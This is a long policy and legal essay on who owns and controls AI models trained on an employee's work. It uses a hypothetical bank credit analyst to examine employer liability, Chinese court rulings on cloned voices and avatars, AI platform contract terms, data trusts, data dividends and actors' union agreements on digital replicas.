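Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. A model isn't an employee, so this rule doesn't apply to it directly, but a firm is unlikely to escape responsibility for its own software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. Andrew Bratt of Gowling WLG likewise expects employers to remain responsible for a digital twin's flawed or discriminatory decisions, no matter whose data trained it.

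The employer's best argument is probably that it bears the losses from the model's mistakes. If a model trained to replicate a bank analyst's work understates a borrower's debts, and the bank lends on that basis, the bank bears the loss. It therefore needs the power to correct the model, restrict what it does and switch it off. It would be unreasonable to let the analyst veto a correction when the bank would have to pay for the mistake.

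However, liability justifies control only while the model is running. Once the bank switches it off, the model can't make new errors, so liability is no reason to keep using it. The bank may need to keep logs of the model's messages to borrowers, but that is a much smaller claim than keeping the model itself. The analyst also bears some of the risk. If the model's memos still carry her name after she leaves, its mistakes will look like hers, and the damages the bank pays won't compensate her for that.

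### Former employees' avatars in China

In 2026 several Chinese disputes tested what a firm can keep. A games and media company in Shandong province trained an avatar on the chat logs, work documents and decision-making habits of a former employee, a human-resources specialist, according to Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026). The avatar answers queries, sends interview invitations, and makes slides and spreadsheets, according to the Jerusalem Post, citing the state-owned Securities Times. A current employee called it "a bit clumsy". Hou (2026), in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, cites a source at the company who said the man had consented. That is presumably why the case led to much public argument but no reported lawsuit.

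Chinese lawyers mostly distinguished between an employee's work and their personal traits. *Digital avatars spark debates over human rights, ethics and job security* (Chen Meiling, 2026) quotes Meng Zedong, a Beijing lawyer, as saying that design drawings and technical plans belong to the company. But he said a person's logical thinking, communication habits and experience are part of their privacy, and the company can't train AI on them without the person's knowledge. In the same article, the law professor Wang Yegang said people who discover they have been copied can demand that the data be deleted and the model destroyed.

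Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, is more favourable to employers. His proposal, quoted in Liu's (2026) China Youth Daily report *职场经验被AI“复制”，员工数字权益如何保护*, would split tacit knowledge by origin. If the knowledge arose mainly from the company's resources and the employee's core duties, the company could make reasonable use of it, much as it can with other work product. To use knowledge that reflects the employee's own character and creativity, the company would need the employee's consent and would have to provide compensation. This sounds fair, but Internet Policy Review's *When workers become ‘skills’* notes that it is often difficult to tell whether a skill came from the organisation's training or from personal development. The analyst learned to distrust optimistic forecasts by working on the bank's bad loans during working hours, but some colleagues who saw the same loans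 never learned to do so.

A court in Hangzhou has ruled in a dispute over an AI copy of a former employee's voice. Zhou worked as a "virtual artist" for a culture and technology company, under a contract that gave the company all intellectual property and other property rights arising from the work. In August 2023 the company asked Zhou to record voice samples, saying it needed them urgently for internal testing. Zhou asked about a contract and a fee but got no clear answer. After leaving in September 2024, Zhou found that the company had trained an AI voice on the recordings and was using it for a character in livestreams, shopping-centre displays and items on the games platform Steam. *离职员工的声音被AI化用于虚拟角色配音* (Luo, 2026) reports that Zhou sued for 100,000 yuan and an apology.

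The company replied that it owned the copyright in the recordings. The court held that this was irrelevant, because assigning intellectual property doesn't assign a person's interest in their own voice. The AI version matched Zhou's intonation and pronunciation so closely that ordinary listeners could identify the speaker. The court ordered the company to stop, apologise in writing and pay 20,000 yuan, and neither side appealed.

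The reasoning has a precedent in an April 2024 ruling by the Beijing Internet Court, which held that a general copyright licence for recordings doesn't cover AI use of the voice. Marks & Clerk's *China new ruling on non-infringement of personality rights by AI voice* explains that decision and also reports a newer ruling that found no infringement. According to The National Law Review, China's Supreme People's Court has designated the 2024 decision a typical case, which gives it more weight elsewhere.

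In a Shenzhen case that did not involve AI, a company kept advertising with a video of an employee for almost a year and a half after she left. Wu (2026), in *公司未经同意用离职员工肖像打广告？*, reports that the court presumed she had consented while she worked there, but held that this consent ended with the job. The judge stated the general rule that permission to use an employee's likeness lasts as long as the employment, unless the parties have agreed on a term.

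These judgments count against Bersin's position where a model has a recognisable voice or face, but they are much less relevant to a model that only writes. The Hangzhou court relied on listeners recognising Zhou, and few people outside the bank could recognise the analyst from a credit memo. Proof is another obstacle for the worker. Caixin's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes Li Yao, a former video editor who spends her evenings searching for company adverts that use a clone of her voice. She can recognise the clone by listening, but it is extremely difficult for someone outside a firm to show that it trained a text model on one person's messages.

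Regulation may not fill the gap. Draft Chinese rules published in April 2026 would bar anyone from modelling a specific person's likeness or voice without consent, and would make whoever actually controls a digital human ultimately responsible for it. The rules were still a draft in August, when *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (Chen Bing, 2026) urged the authorities to bring them into force. Chen describes digital humans as figures that simulate human appearance, which suggests a text-only copy of an analyst would fall outside the rules.

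### When the analyst resigns

Suppose the analyst gives notice under her existing contract, which doesn't mention models. In the United States or Britain, the position would be roughly this:

| Part | What the bank can probably do | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Work data | Keep the memos and loan files, some of which it must retain as records | Training new models on her private messages |
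| Memory store | Let colleagues search the bank's documents | Keeping the persona prompt, which describes her and not the loans |
| Adapter | Go on using it internally, if the platform's terms allow | Licensing it to other firms, or training successors on it |
| Name and voice | Keep her name on memos she wrote | Any new use, unless she agrees to it |
| Outputs | Keep and use existing drafts | Presenting new drafts as her opinion |
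| Access keys | Cancel hers and give the model its own | Letting the model act in conversations that people think are with her |

Data protection law could narrow the middle column. In *AI 'digital Twins' In The Workplace*, Brennan (2026) doubts that employees in Britain could reasonably expect the firm to turn information it collected for everyday work into a model of them. The analyst wouldn't gain much from her right to take data with her, though, because the persona prompt consists mostly of inferences. Ekelhart and colleagues note that the European right to data portability covers personal data that she provided herself, but not what software inferred from it.

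The hardest issue to settle is information that has already spread beyond the original model. Suppose she once corrected a draft because it accepted a finance director's forecast without question. The platform logs the correction. Someone at the bank approves it as an example of good practice, pairs the original draft with the corrected one, and uses the pair to train an adapter for the whole credit department. The bank can then delete everything labelled as her model and lose very little. Ekelhart and colleagues trace a similar path for a support worker's correction, and observe that deleting logs after ninety days has little effect on a model tuned on them in the second week.

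A written agreement would therefore need to name the records the bank may use, say whether it may train successors or license the model to others, and set how long each use may continue after she leaves and what she is paid for it. It should also require the bank to remove her name from the model on her last day. According to SHRM's *Protecting Digital Personas*, Daryl Plummer of Gartner predicted in late 2024 that within three years 70% of new employment contracts would include licensing terms for AI versions of employees. In June 2026, Brennan found that very few contracts explicitly covered AI systems trained on employees' behaviour.

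The bank has reasons to want such terms too. Brennan thinks that without clear wording in the contract, an employee who refuses to help build her twin is unlikely to be in fundamental breach, and an employer that tries to force her risks a constructive dismissal claim. Employees who distrust the arrangement may also keep their best knowledge to themselves. It makes sense to negotiate when the bank proposes the model, because neither side would know its worth on the employee's first day.

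A fair default would let the bank keep its documents and the tools for searching them, and use the model that imitates the analyst for a handover period of perhaps six months. After that, the bank would have to pay to renew. The analyst could take general lessons with her if someone had separated them from the borrowers' details. Ekelhart and colleagues suggest doing this when the system writes each memory, by storing the rule of thumb apart from the case that prompted it and recording who contributed it and which later models used it. It is still unknown whether software can make that split reliably. Also, the bank can promise the analyst only the kinds of deletion and export that its supplier can carry out.

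## The case for the developer, and what platform terms say

The platform that hosts the analyst's model and the laboratory that built its base model have little use for a copy of one credit analyst. Both would still oppose a law that gave the whole model to her or the bank, and some of their reasons are good.

### What the developer contributes and what it risks

The laboratory paid to train the base model, and the adapter is useless without it. For example, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and versions that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples, will stop working on the same schedule. OpenAI gave three months' notice, on 14 October, although its general policy is to give at least six months for generally available models. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January even existing customers won't be able to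 start training a replacement there. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity that keeps an old model running.

In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one user had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give a character a consistent personality, because a prompt and retrieval weren't enough, and asked what would happen next. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, had invited such customers to fine-tune again on its platform. Under this offer, customers moved their training data but not the trained weights. They had to sign up by the end of March 2026, and Microsoft plans to retire its fine-tuned GPT-4o models a year after that.

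The adapter's dependence on the base model gives the laboratory a lot of power, but it's a weak ground for owning the adapter. A restaurant's landlord can charge rent and end the lease with proper notice, but has no claim to the recipes. Similarly, a laboratory can fairly charge for using the base model and retire it with proper notice, because keeping an old model running for a handful of customers ties up expensive hardware.

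The developer has a much better claim to anything it built from many customers' data, such as the shared bank of corrections in the system that Sui and colleagues tested.

Developers can also point to the risk of misuse. A thief who copied the analyst's model could use it to imitate her, cite details of a current deal, and ask the payments team to send a loan to a different account. The platform can watch for odd requests and shut the model down if it runs on the platform's servers, but not if the thief has a copy on a laptop. A platform can also check who is making a clone. Delphi (2024), which sells clones of experts, lets users clone only themselves or people who have given explicit permission. It asks each new user for a picture of themselves holding photo ID, and its staff check every sign-up by hand. Customers who pay for its top tier also get monitoring for unauthorised uses of their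 likeness and legal help against impersonators.

But developers use their contracts to pass much of this risk to the customer. ElevenLabs sells synthetic and cloned voices. Its *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026) require users to cover the company's losses from claims over their content, and limit the company's own liability to $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), which govern a fine-tuning service called Tinker, contain the same cap, but it doesn't apply to the customer's duty to cover the company's losses, among other exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for their agents' actions. But unlike the other two companies, OpenAI will defend business customers against claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property.

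So a developer that claims control because it bears the risk is partly relying on risk it has passed to others. It does keep some of the risk. A borrower who loses money to a cloned voice never agreed to a $100 cap and may sue the developer directly, and a contract with the bank will not satisfy a regulator.

The developer's best argument is that some limits should bind every customer, whoever owns the adapter, because they protect people outside the contract. OpenAI has a feature that makes synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers may not use it to reproduce a person's voice without that person's express consent, and they must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Thinking Machines Lab forbids customers from passing off a model's output as human work. Without such limits, if the bank owned the analyst's model, it could have the model phone borrowers in her voice after she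 left. If she owned it, she could have it write to them as though she still worked at the bank. The borrowers need protection in both cases, and neither owner should be able to waive it.

### The terms of five services

Companies already divide up these rights in their standard terms. The table compares Delphi, ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Tinker. OpenAI's column covers both its workplace product, ChatGPT Enterprise, and its fine-tuning service, because the same agreement applies to both. The clauses on ownership and termination come from the May 2025 version of that agreement, which OpenAI replaced on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that OpenAI still refuses to transfer ownership in the newer version. Delphi's column is based on its blog posts, which are public promises and not a contract.

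| | Delphi | ElevenLabs | OpenAI (ChatGPT Enterprise and fine-tuning) | Thinking Machines Lab (Tinker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May and August 2024 | 9 October 2026 | Agreement: May 2025. Service terms: 13 November 2026 | 10 January 2026 |
| Inputs and outputs | Unclear | The user keeps the rights in both | The customer owns both | The company claims neither |
| Trained model | The person "owns and controls" the clone, by the company's account | No clear owner of the voice model | The customer gets no intellectual property in the services | The company keeps its base model and doesn't claim the customer's changes |
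| Licence the company takes | Unclear | Perpetual and irrevocable, over content and voice models | What it needs to run the service, but irrevocable for a shared GPT | What it needs to run the service and obey the law |
| Training other models | Not external ones | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the customer agrees | No |
| Export of weights | Unclear | No right to the voice model | No | Yes for listed open models, no for the company's own |
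| Termination, sale or insolvency | The company deletes data on request | The company can end the service without notice. No clause on sale or insolvency | The company deletes content within 30 days. Either side can leave if the other becomes insolvent | 30 days to export, unless the customer broke the terms. A buyer can take over the contract. Either side can leave if the other becomes insolvent |

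ElevenLabs takes the broadest licence, which covers the user's voice and other signs of their persona and lets the company use them to develop new products. The company promises not to sell the voice on its own without permission. Users can delete a voice model and opt out of training, but opting out doesn't affect anything the company has already made from their recordings. *Digital Doppelgangers* (Methuku and Myakala, 2025) asks whether a company may keep derivative versions after someone deletes their clone. Under its contract, ElevenLabs may keep those that come from training before the opt-out. Data protection law may give users more rights, and the company has separate terms for Europe.

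The comparison suggests that developers don't need so broad a licence to provide a service. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' content by default, and Thinking Machines Lab rules it out. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers allows fine-tuning solely for the customer's "benefit and use". According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI has also committed not to share one customer's fine-tuned model with others.

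OpenAI's terms for custom GPTs are less generous. A GPT is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and files, so it resembles the analyst's persona prompt and memory store more than her adapter. Anyone who shares a GPT gives OpenAI an irrevocable licence to copy, modify and distribute it, and to make it available to other users. The clause has no exception for sharing within one firm, and the service terms override the main agreement when the two conflict. OpenAI presumably has no plans to publish a bank's internal GPTs, but a careful lawyer at the bank would still ask for a written exception before anyone there shared a GPT built from the analyst's working habits.

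Companies tend to promise more in their marketing than in their contracts. In *Welcome to MODEL-1*, Personal AI tells customers that the model is "completely yours" and that they have "total control and ownership". In an older version of its terms, the company made a narrower promise, that the user's raw "Memory Stack" (the texts, photos and other material they upload) would remain theirs. Delphi's statement about its clones needs the same scrutiny. Someone who owns a clone but can't run it anywhere else has the kind of ownership that Jurcys and colleagues call illusory.

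Companies other than the supplier may also handle the data. In Eightfold's *Digital Twin Standalone Product Terms*, which cover a workplace product, the customer authorises another company, Wisdom Labs AI, to process data in order to provide the software. A bank that negotiates a deletion clause with its supplier needs to check that the clause covers any other company that processes the data.

### Why owning the data doesn't bring the weights

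A customer can own all its data and have no right to a model trained on it, partly because of how these contracts define content. The customer's content is roughly what it puts into the service and what comes out. The memos that trained the analyst's adapter are inputs and the drafts the model writes are outputs, but the adapter itself is neither. ElevenLabs states explicitly that "Output" doesn't include its models. A term saying "You own your content" therefore doesn't give the customer ownership of the weights.

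Suppose the platform uses Tinker to fine-tune one of Thinking Machines Lab's own models on the analyst's memos. As SiliconANGLE (2025) explains, Tinker trains only the added parameters, A and B. These form the adapter's correction, BA, to the base model's weights, W. The company keeps W but claims no ownership of the customer's "incremental changes", which would seem to cover BA. However, the customer has a right to download only what the company calls Available Weights, which are the weights of certain open models and the customer's modifications of them. The company's own models are excluded unless it agrees otherwise in writing. So the platform could have an undisputed claim to BA but no way to get a copy of it, or of the W needed to run it.

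A platform can also decline to claim ownership of an adapter without granting it to the customer. It is unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in numbers that a training run computed, so the adapter might not be anyone's property. In that case, whoever has the file decides what happens to it, subject to contract and data protection law.

The result is different if the platform picks an open model on the first day. Anyone can then get W, the platform can download BA, and the two will run together on the bank's own servers. The data and the ownership clause are the same in both cases, but the choice of base model, which an engineer may have made to save money or improve the drafts, matters more than either. Thinking Machines Lab also treats its own models differently across its services, and doesn't let users of its free research service fine-tune them at all.

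Even clear ownership can come with restrictions. OpenAI assigns all output to the customer but, with some exceptions, forbids the customer to use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI's own. A bank might want to train a successor to the analyst's model on two years of that model's drafts. A system for writing credit memos probably would not compete with OpenAI, but the bank would have to consider whether it does before training on the drafts, even though it owns them.

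The analyst has a more basic difficulty because she isn't a party to the contract. OpenAI's terms settle ownership "as between Customer and OpenAI", and the customer is the bank or the platform. Even a clause that gave the customer every right in the model would give her nothing. Thinking Machines Lab states that third parties have no rights under its agreement. Opening the account herself may not protect her either. If she registers with ElevenLabs using her work email address and records her own voice, the company may treat the bank as being in charge of the personal data in the account and follow the bank's instructions.

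### Which clause matters to the bank and the analyst

Suppose first that the bank wants to move to a cheaper platform. If the adapter is built on an open model, the bank needs its present platform to download the file and hand it over. Tinker's terms allow the download, but the platform has to hand over the file only if its contract with the bank requires it. If the adapter is built on a proprietary model, the bank can take the memos, prompts and past drafts and pay someone to train a new version. If that model is GPT-4.1, everyone loses the use of the adapter in January 2027, whoever owns it under the contracts.

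The bank could also lose the model through the platform's mistake. Thinking Machines Lab normally gives a departing customer thirty days to export its files, but not if it ended the contract because the customer broke the terms. Here the customer is the platform, and one of those terms forbids uploading legally protected information, including financial information. Six years of memos about borrowers' private accounts would very likely break it. A large platform would presumably negotiate an enterprise agreement, which takes precedence over the standard terms. Without one, the bank could lose its model because of a clause about uploads, which a lawyer checking only for ownership terms could easily miss.

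If Thinking Machines Lab were sold, the buyer could take over its contracts without asking customers, though a customer that disliked the buyer could give notice and export its files. The company can also end the agreement if one of its competitors buys the customer.

A supplier's insolvency is worse. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both let a customer leave if the supplier becomes insolvent, but leaving doesn't give the customer its weights. Thinking Machines Lab promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep files available for the thirty days, and it may not be able to do much if it can't pay for hosting. The bank's best protection is to copy the adapter and an open base model while the service still works.

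When the analyst resigns, the most important clause is the definition of the customer. The bank holds the accounts, so only the bank can delete the model. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the bank's administrators may be able to read, share and remove what she has put into the system. OpenAI makes the bank responsible for getting any consent this requires from its staff. That is the closest any of these companies comes to a clause in her favour, but the agreement is between the bank and OpenAI, and she isn't a party to it. If she wants the model deleted when she leaves, she needs the bank to promise to delete it, and the bank needs a matching promise from the platform.

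### Which of the developer's interests need ownership

The laboratory needs to own its base model, or at least to keep the weights secret. If every customer who trained an adapter could demand those weights as well, the laboratory would give up its most valuable asset for the price of a subscription. A platform has the same interest in what it has built from all its customers' histories. Neither interest extends to the analyst's adapter. Exporting the adapter would reveal the dimensions of the matrices it corrects, which a laboratory may prefer to hide, but a confidentiality clause can protect that information.

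Developers also need to be paid and to improve their products. Subscriptions provide the income. To improve a product, a developer can ask customers for a licence to use particular records for a stated purpose and period, and accept that some will refuse. An irrevocable licence over someone's voice is much more than the developer needs for this.

Preventing misuse is harder. A developer can set limits on a model it doesn't own. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who downloads weights the company releases, and it also covers modified versions. But once someone has downloaded the weights, the company can only sue, not switch the model off, and a fraudster is unlikely to worry about a breach of contract. This is a serious argument for keeping the riskiest models, such as cloned voices, on the developer's servers.

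That argument supports possession, though, which doesn't require ownership. The platform could hold the analyst's adapter as a custodian, running it on the customer's instructions and suspending it in an emergency, with no right to use it for anything else. Possession is also easier to justify for a voice model that could fool a borrower on the phone than for an adapter that makes credit memos a little more sceptical.

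Safety policies can also contain rules that have little to do with safety. Thinking Machines Lab's acceptable use policy forbids fraud and impersonation, but the same list also forbids building competing products or using the service to the company's "detriment or disadvantage". ElevenLabs can suspend a user if it alone decides that their content is reasonably likely to break its terms. Developers need some discretion, since nobody can list every fraud in advance. But limits that bind every customer are justified by the people they protect, and a ban on competitors protects only the developer. The developer can still put such a ban in the contract as an ordinary commercial term that customers can negotiate.

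The penalty should also fit the breach. If a customer has used a cloned voice for fraud, the developer has good reason to withhold the voice model. But if the platform has fallen behind on its bills, there's no safety reason for the bank to lose the adapter. Thinking Machines Lab's exception to the thirty-day window doesn't distinguish between fraud and late payment.

The developer must also be free to retire old models, and this doesn't require ownership either. The customer needs enough notice to train a replacement, its training examples in a form another service can read, and a set of test cases to check the new version against the old. For the analyst's model, the test cases might be fifty old loan files with the memos she wrote. The bank already has both, so it could start assembling the set before any supplier announces a shutdown date.

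## The case for collective ownership: data trusts, unions and data dividends

The analyst can't change the terms between the bank and the platform by herself. If she refuses to let the bank copy her, it can copy a colleague, whose model will be good enough for most loans. But if the bank has forty credit analysts and all of them refuse, it has no model. A joint claim is also easier to state than forty separate ones, because once a platform has trained a shared adapter on all forty analysts' memos, nobody can say which numbers in it came from her memos. Some economic models also support collective over individual ownership of data.

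The forty could put their rights into a trust or bargain through a union. They could also ask the state to tax AI companies and share out the money.

### A data trust for forty analysts

In a trust, a trustee holds rights for beneficiaries and must manage them in the beneficiaries' interests. In 2019, Delacroix and Lawrence proposed in *Bottom-up data Trusts* that people pool their rights over personal data in this way. The members would both set up the trust and benefit from it. People could switch between many trusts with different aims, which might include earning the most income or supporting medical research.

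If the forty analysts signed a trust deed, they would transfer rights over data, while the files could stay on the bank's servers. The distinction matters because a legal report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded that data can't be property in the sense that trust law requires. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust always holds rights. When a solicitor keeps clients' money in a bank account, the solicitor holds in trust a right to payment from the bank. Trustees could similarly hold an analyst's rights to see her data, move it elsewhere or have it erased.

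This is a good answer to the property objection, but it leaves the analysts with little to put into the trust. The bank owns the copyright in their memos, so they can't transfer it. European data protection law gives them rights over their personal data, but a company can refuse to erase data if it has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping it. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledged that the law did not yet let people hand their rights of access, portability and erasure to a trustee, and that legislators would have to change this. California lets people appoint an agent to request access or deletion, and employees have had these rights since 2023.

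The analysts' most valuable contribution to the trust would be a right under their employment contracts that barred the bank from copying how anyone works without a licence from the trust. The trustees could then sell licences. Without such a clause, or a statute to the same effect, they would mostly be requesting data.

The trustees would owe the members undivided loyalty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. They could charge a fee but not otherwise profit, so a trustee who owned shares in the platform would have a conflict of interest. If a member sued, the trustees would have to show they had acted in the members' interests, and a court could intervene. Delacroix and Lawrence use this standard to reject the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to place similar duties on the companies that collect data. They argue that a company can't give undivided loyalty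 to its users when it must also make money from their data for its shareholders. By this reasoning, neither the bank nor the platform could be the analysts' trustee.

The trustees would negotiate one licence for everyone. They might offer the bank a year's use of the models for internal drafting, on condition that it doesn't rent them to other lenders and removes each person's name when she leaves. Their bargaining power would come from being able to withdraw all forty models at once. To allow this kind of withdrawal, Delacroix and Lawrence want trustees to be able to move and erase data within milliseconds through direct connections between computers, whereas European law gives companies a month to answer a request for access. Erasing the analysts' records wouldn't be enough, because a trained adapter works without the records it was trained on, so the licence would also have to cover the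 adapters and memory stores.

Delacroix and Lawrence don't propose a rule for dividing the income, so the deed would need one. Suppose the bank pays $400,000 a year and the trust spends a tenth of it on running costs. The deed could divide half of the remaining $360,000 equally and half according to use. Each of the 40 members would get $4,500 from the first half. If the analyst's model wrote 5% of all the drafts, she would get another $9,000, or $13,500 in all. An equal division of the full $360,000 would give her $9,000. Paying by use rewards the people whose models the bank finds most useful, but it requires separate models. With a shared adapter, the platform can't measure how much each member's judgement contributed to a memo, and the members would have to settle for equal shares or a rough measure such as years of service.

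To leave the trust, the analyst only has to tell the trustees to stop exercising her rights, and she can join another. The platform can then delete her private adapter and persona prompt, but not her contribution to a shared adapter. Delacroix and Lawrence see the same difficulty with any data that concerns several people, and leave each trust to decide how to resolve it. The analysts' deed could require the bank to retrain the shared adapter without her memos within a year, and to keep paying her until it did.

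No pilot seems to have tested an arrangement like this. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who worked on data trusts and similar projects. It found that existing projects performed many of the functions of a data trust but had difficulty performing all of them together. Its case studies were Driver's Seat, a driver-owned co-operative that used its members' pooled data to help them work more effectively; MIDATA, a Swiss health-data co-operative; and Open Humans, through which people share personal data with research projects. These projects are evidence that people will pool data under common rules, but they provide much less evidence about whether trustees could make an employer stop using a model of its own staff.

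A Dutch case came closer to a dispute with an employer. Drivers demanded their data from Uber with the help of Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that wanted to pool the data. Uber argued that requesting data for this purpose was an abuse of the drivers' data rights. An Amsterdam court rejected that argument in 2021 but granted only some of the requests. In 2023 an appeal court ordered Uber to disclose more. So workers can exercise their individual rights for a collective purpose even where they can't transfer those rights to a trustee.

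### From data as labour to a dividend

A data dividend is a payment to individuals or the public from the revenue that companies earn from data. The idea grew out of the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's argument in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that online services depend on unpaid contributions from millions of people. Machine translation, for instance, takes work from human translators but needs the phrases they keep producing. Lanier wanted services to make small payments whenever they used someone's contribution.

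In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors contrast treating data as capital, a by-product of people's activities that companies may collect and keep, with treating it as labour, for which people should be paid. According to the paper, people aren't paid because a few large platforms already get the data in exchange for free services. One remedy it proposes is a union of data workers, who could boycott a platform as well as strike because they would also be its customers.

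The data-as-labour argument fits the analyst unusually well because her memos were labour. The bank will answer that it has already paid for them, but it set her salary when a memo could inform only a few decisions, before anyone could use it to train a model that writes more memos. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim to be paid for the use of her memos in training.

In February 2019, Governor Gavin Newsom of California told the state legislature that consumers should share in the wealth created from their data. He asked his staff to develop a proposal for a "data dividend", but California never introduced such a dividend. A dividend can pay everyone the same amount, whereas a wage depends on what each person contributed, which is very hard to measure for data.

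Recent proposals for AI rely even less on data. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei would consider taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) argues that a tax is the best way to secure the public's position as a "co-owner of AI". In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne calls for a national fund to share the wealth from AI.

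The size of a dividend is easy to estimate. If companies earn revenue R, the state takes a share t, and N people divide the proceeds equally, each receives:

D = tR/N

If AI companies earned $200 billion a year from American customers and Congress divided 5% of it equally among 270 million adults, each would get about $37 a year. If the analyst earns $150,000 a year, paying every adult 1% of her salary would take $405 billion, about twice the companies' entire revenue from American customers.

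Restricting the payment to people who have been copied still leaves it small. If the platform charges $2,000 a year for each model, a 5% levy yields $100 a year for each person copied, however many there are, because each new recipient adds only one subscription. The levy also misses most of the value. If the model saves the bank a third of the analyst's time, that work is worth $50,000 a year, but the gain doesn't appear in the platform's revenue.

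Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would produce a larger payment because it taxes the companies' value rather than their annual revenue. The biggest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in their own stock into a sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts the fund at about $7 trillion and the initial annual payout at 5%. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The fund would also pay for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The estimate depends on share prices holding up, and if companies pay no dividends, the fund would have to raise the cash another way, perhaps by selling shares.

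A dividend reaches people whom no trust or union would include, such as the graduate the bank no longer needs to hire, but it gives the analyst no say over the model. Sanders's fund would provide some control, since an independent commission could block company decisions that harmed the public. However, the commission would have power over the largest AI companies, and it seems unlikely to tell a bank what to do with one analyst's adapter.

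Paying people after their work has been copied also leaves employers with the same reasons to copy it. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want AI to make human expertise more valuable. Their nine policy directions include a stronger voice for workers and intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. Both would apply before the bank had copied the analyst's work, when she still had bargaining power.

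### What actors' unions have won

Actors already have collective agreements about digital replicas, which are copies of a performer's voice or likeness. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, negotiated the first detailed terms for film and television, which separate ownership from control. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that the employer legally owns a replica made during a production but can't use it without the performer's consent and, in most cases, further payment.

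SAG-AFTRA's guide to the 2023 contract, *Digital Replicas 101*, sets out what counts as consent. The producer must give the performer a "reasonably specific description of the intended use", and the performer must sign or initial the clause separately. The producer must usually give 48 hours' notice before scanning someone. Consent covers only a specific project. The union tells its members that a producer who wants to use a replica throughout a television series must identify each episode and describe the use in each. American advertising has similar rules, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025).

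The producer must estimate in good faith how many days the actor would have needed to perform the replica's scenes, and pay the higher of the actor's own daily rate and the union minimum for each day. An actor on $3,000 a day whose scenes would have taken four days gets $12,000. There are exceptions, such as when the actor's existing fee would have covered the extra work. The actor also receives residuals, the payments for later showings, if performing the scenes in person would have earned them.

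In June 2026 the union's members ratified a new four-year agreement, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Several of its changes address problems that the analyst has too. They appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026):

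| Problem | What the 2026 agreement requires |
|---|---|
| The employer builds a copy from existing records, without the person's help | A replica made from ordinary footage has the same protection as one made from a scan |
| The person brings her own replica | The producer must pay at least the day rate, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them |
| The employer transfers the replica to another company | The producer remains responsible, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the same obligations in writing |
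| The employer uses replicas to sit out a strike | The producer can't use a replica if this requires consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| Too many people have access | The producer must limit access to those with a legitimate business need |

The strike rule protects the union's power to win the other rules. Without it, a bank with forty good models could wait out a strike by forty analysts, at least for a while.

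The actors' pay rule is harder to apply in an office. At $150,000 for 250 working days, the analyst earns $600 a day. If a memo takes her two days and the model writes fifty overnight, the rule would require $60,000 for one night's work. No bank would pay that, because it would save nothing by using the model. The rule works for films partly because each film needs a limited number of scenes. A union of analysts would more likely negotiate a fraction of the usual rate. At a tenth, the bank would owe $6,000 for the night's work and would still have good reason to use the model.

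The union got less on two other points. If a producer sells a licence to train a commercial AI system on its films, it must notify the union and, on request, discuss the terms, including "remuneration, if any". That is much weaker than a right to refuse. The union had been expected to ask for a payment whenever a producer used a "synthetic", meaning an invented performer who resembles nobody. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* cites studio sources who called this a nonstarter. The agreement instead requires a producer who wants to give a synthetic a human role to bargain with the union and show that the synthetic adds "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. It doesn't define this phrase, so arbitrators may have to.

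Without the rule on synthetics, producers would use invented actors to avoid the consent and payment required for replicas. The bank could do the same by blending several analysts' work into a nameless "Credit Assistant", so any agreement for analysts would need to cover blended models as well as individual ones.

British actors are close to similar protection. In November 2026 their union, Equity, announced what it calls the first collective AI protections in UK film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*. The three-year deal limits consent to a specific project and restricts the use of replicas during strikes. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) reported that the deal still needed a vote by 8,000 members.

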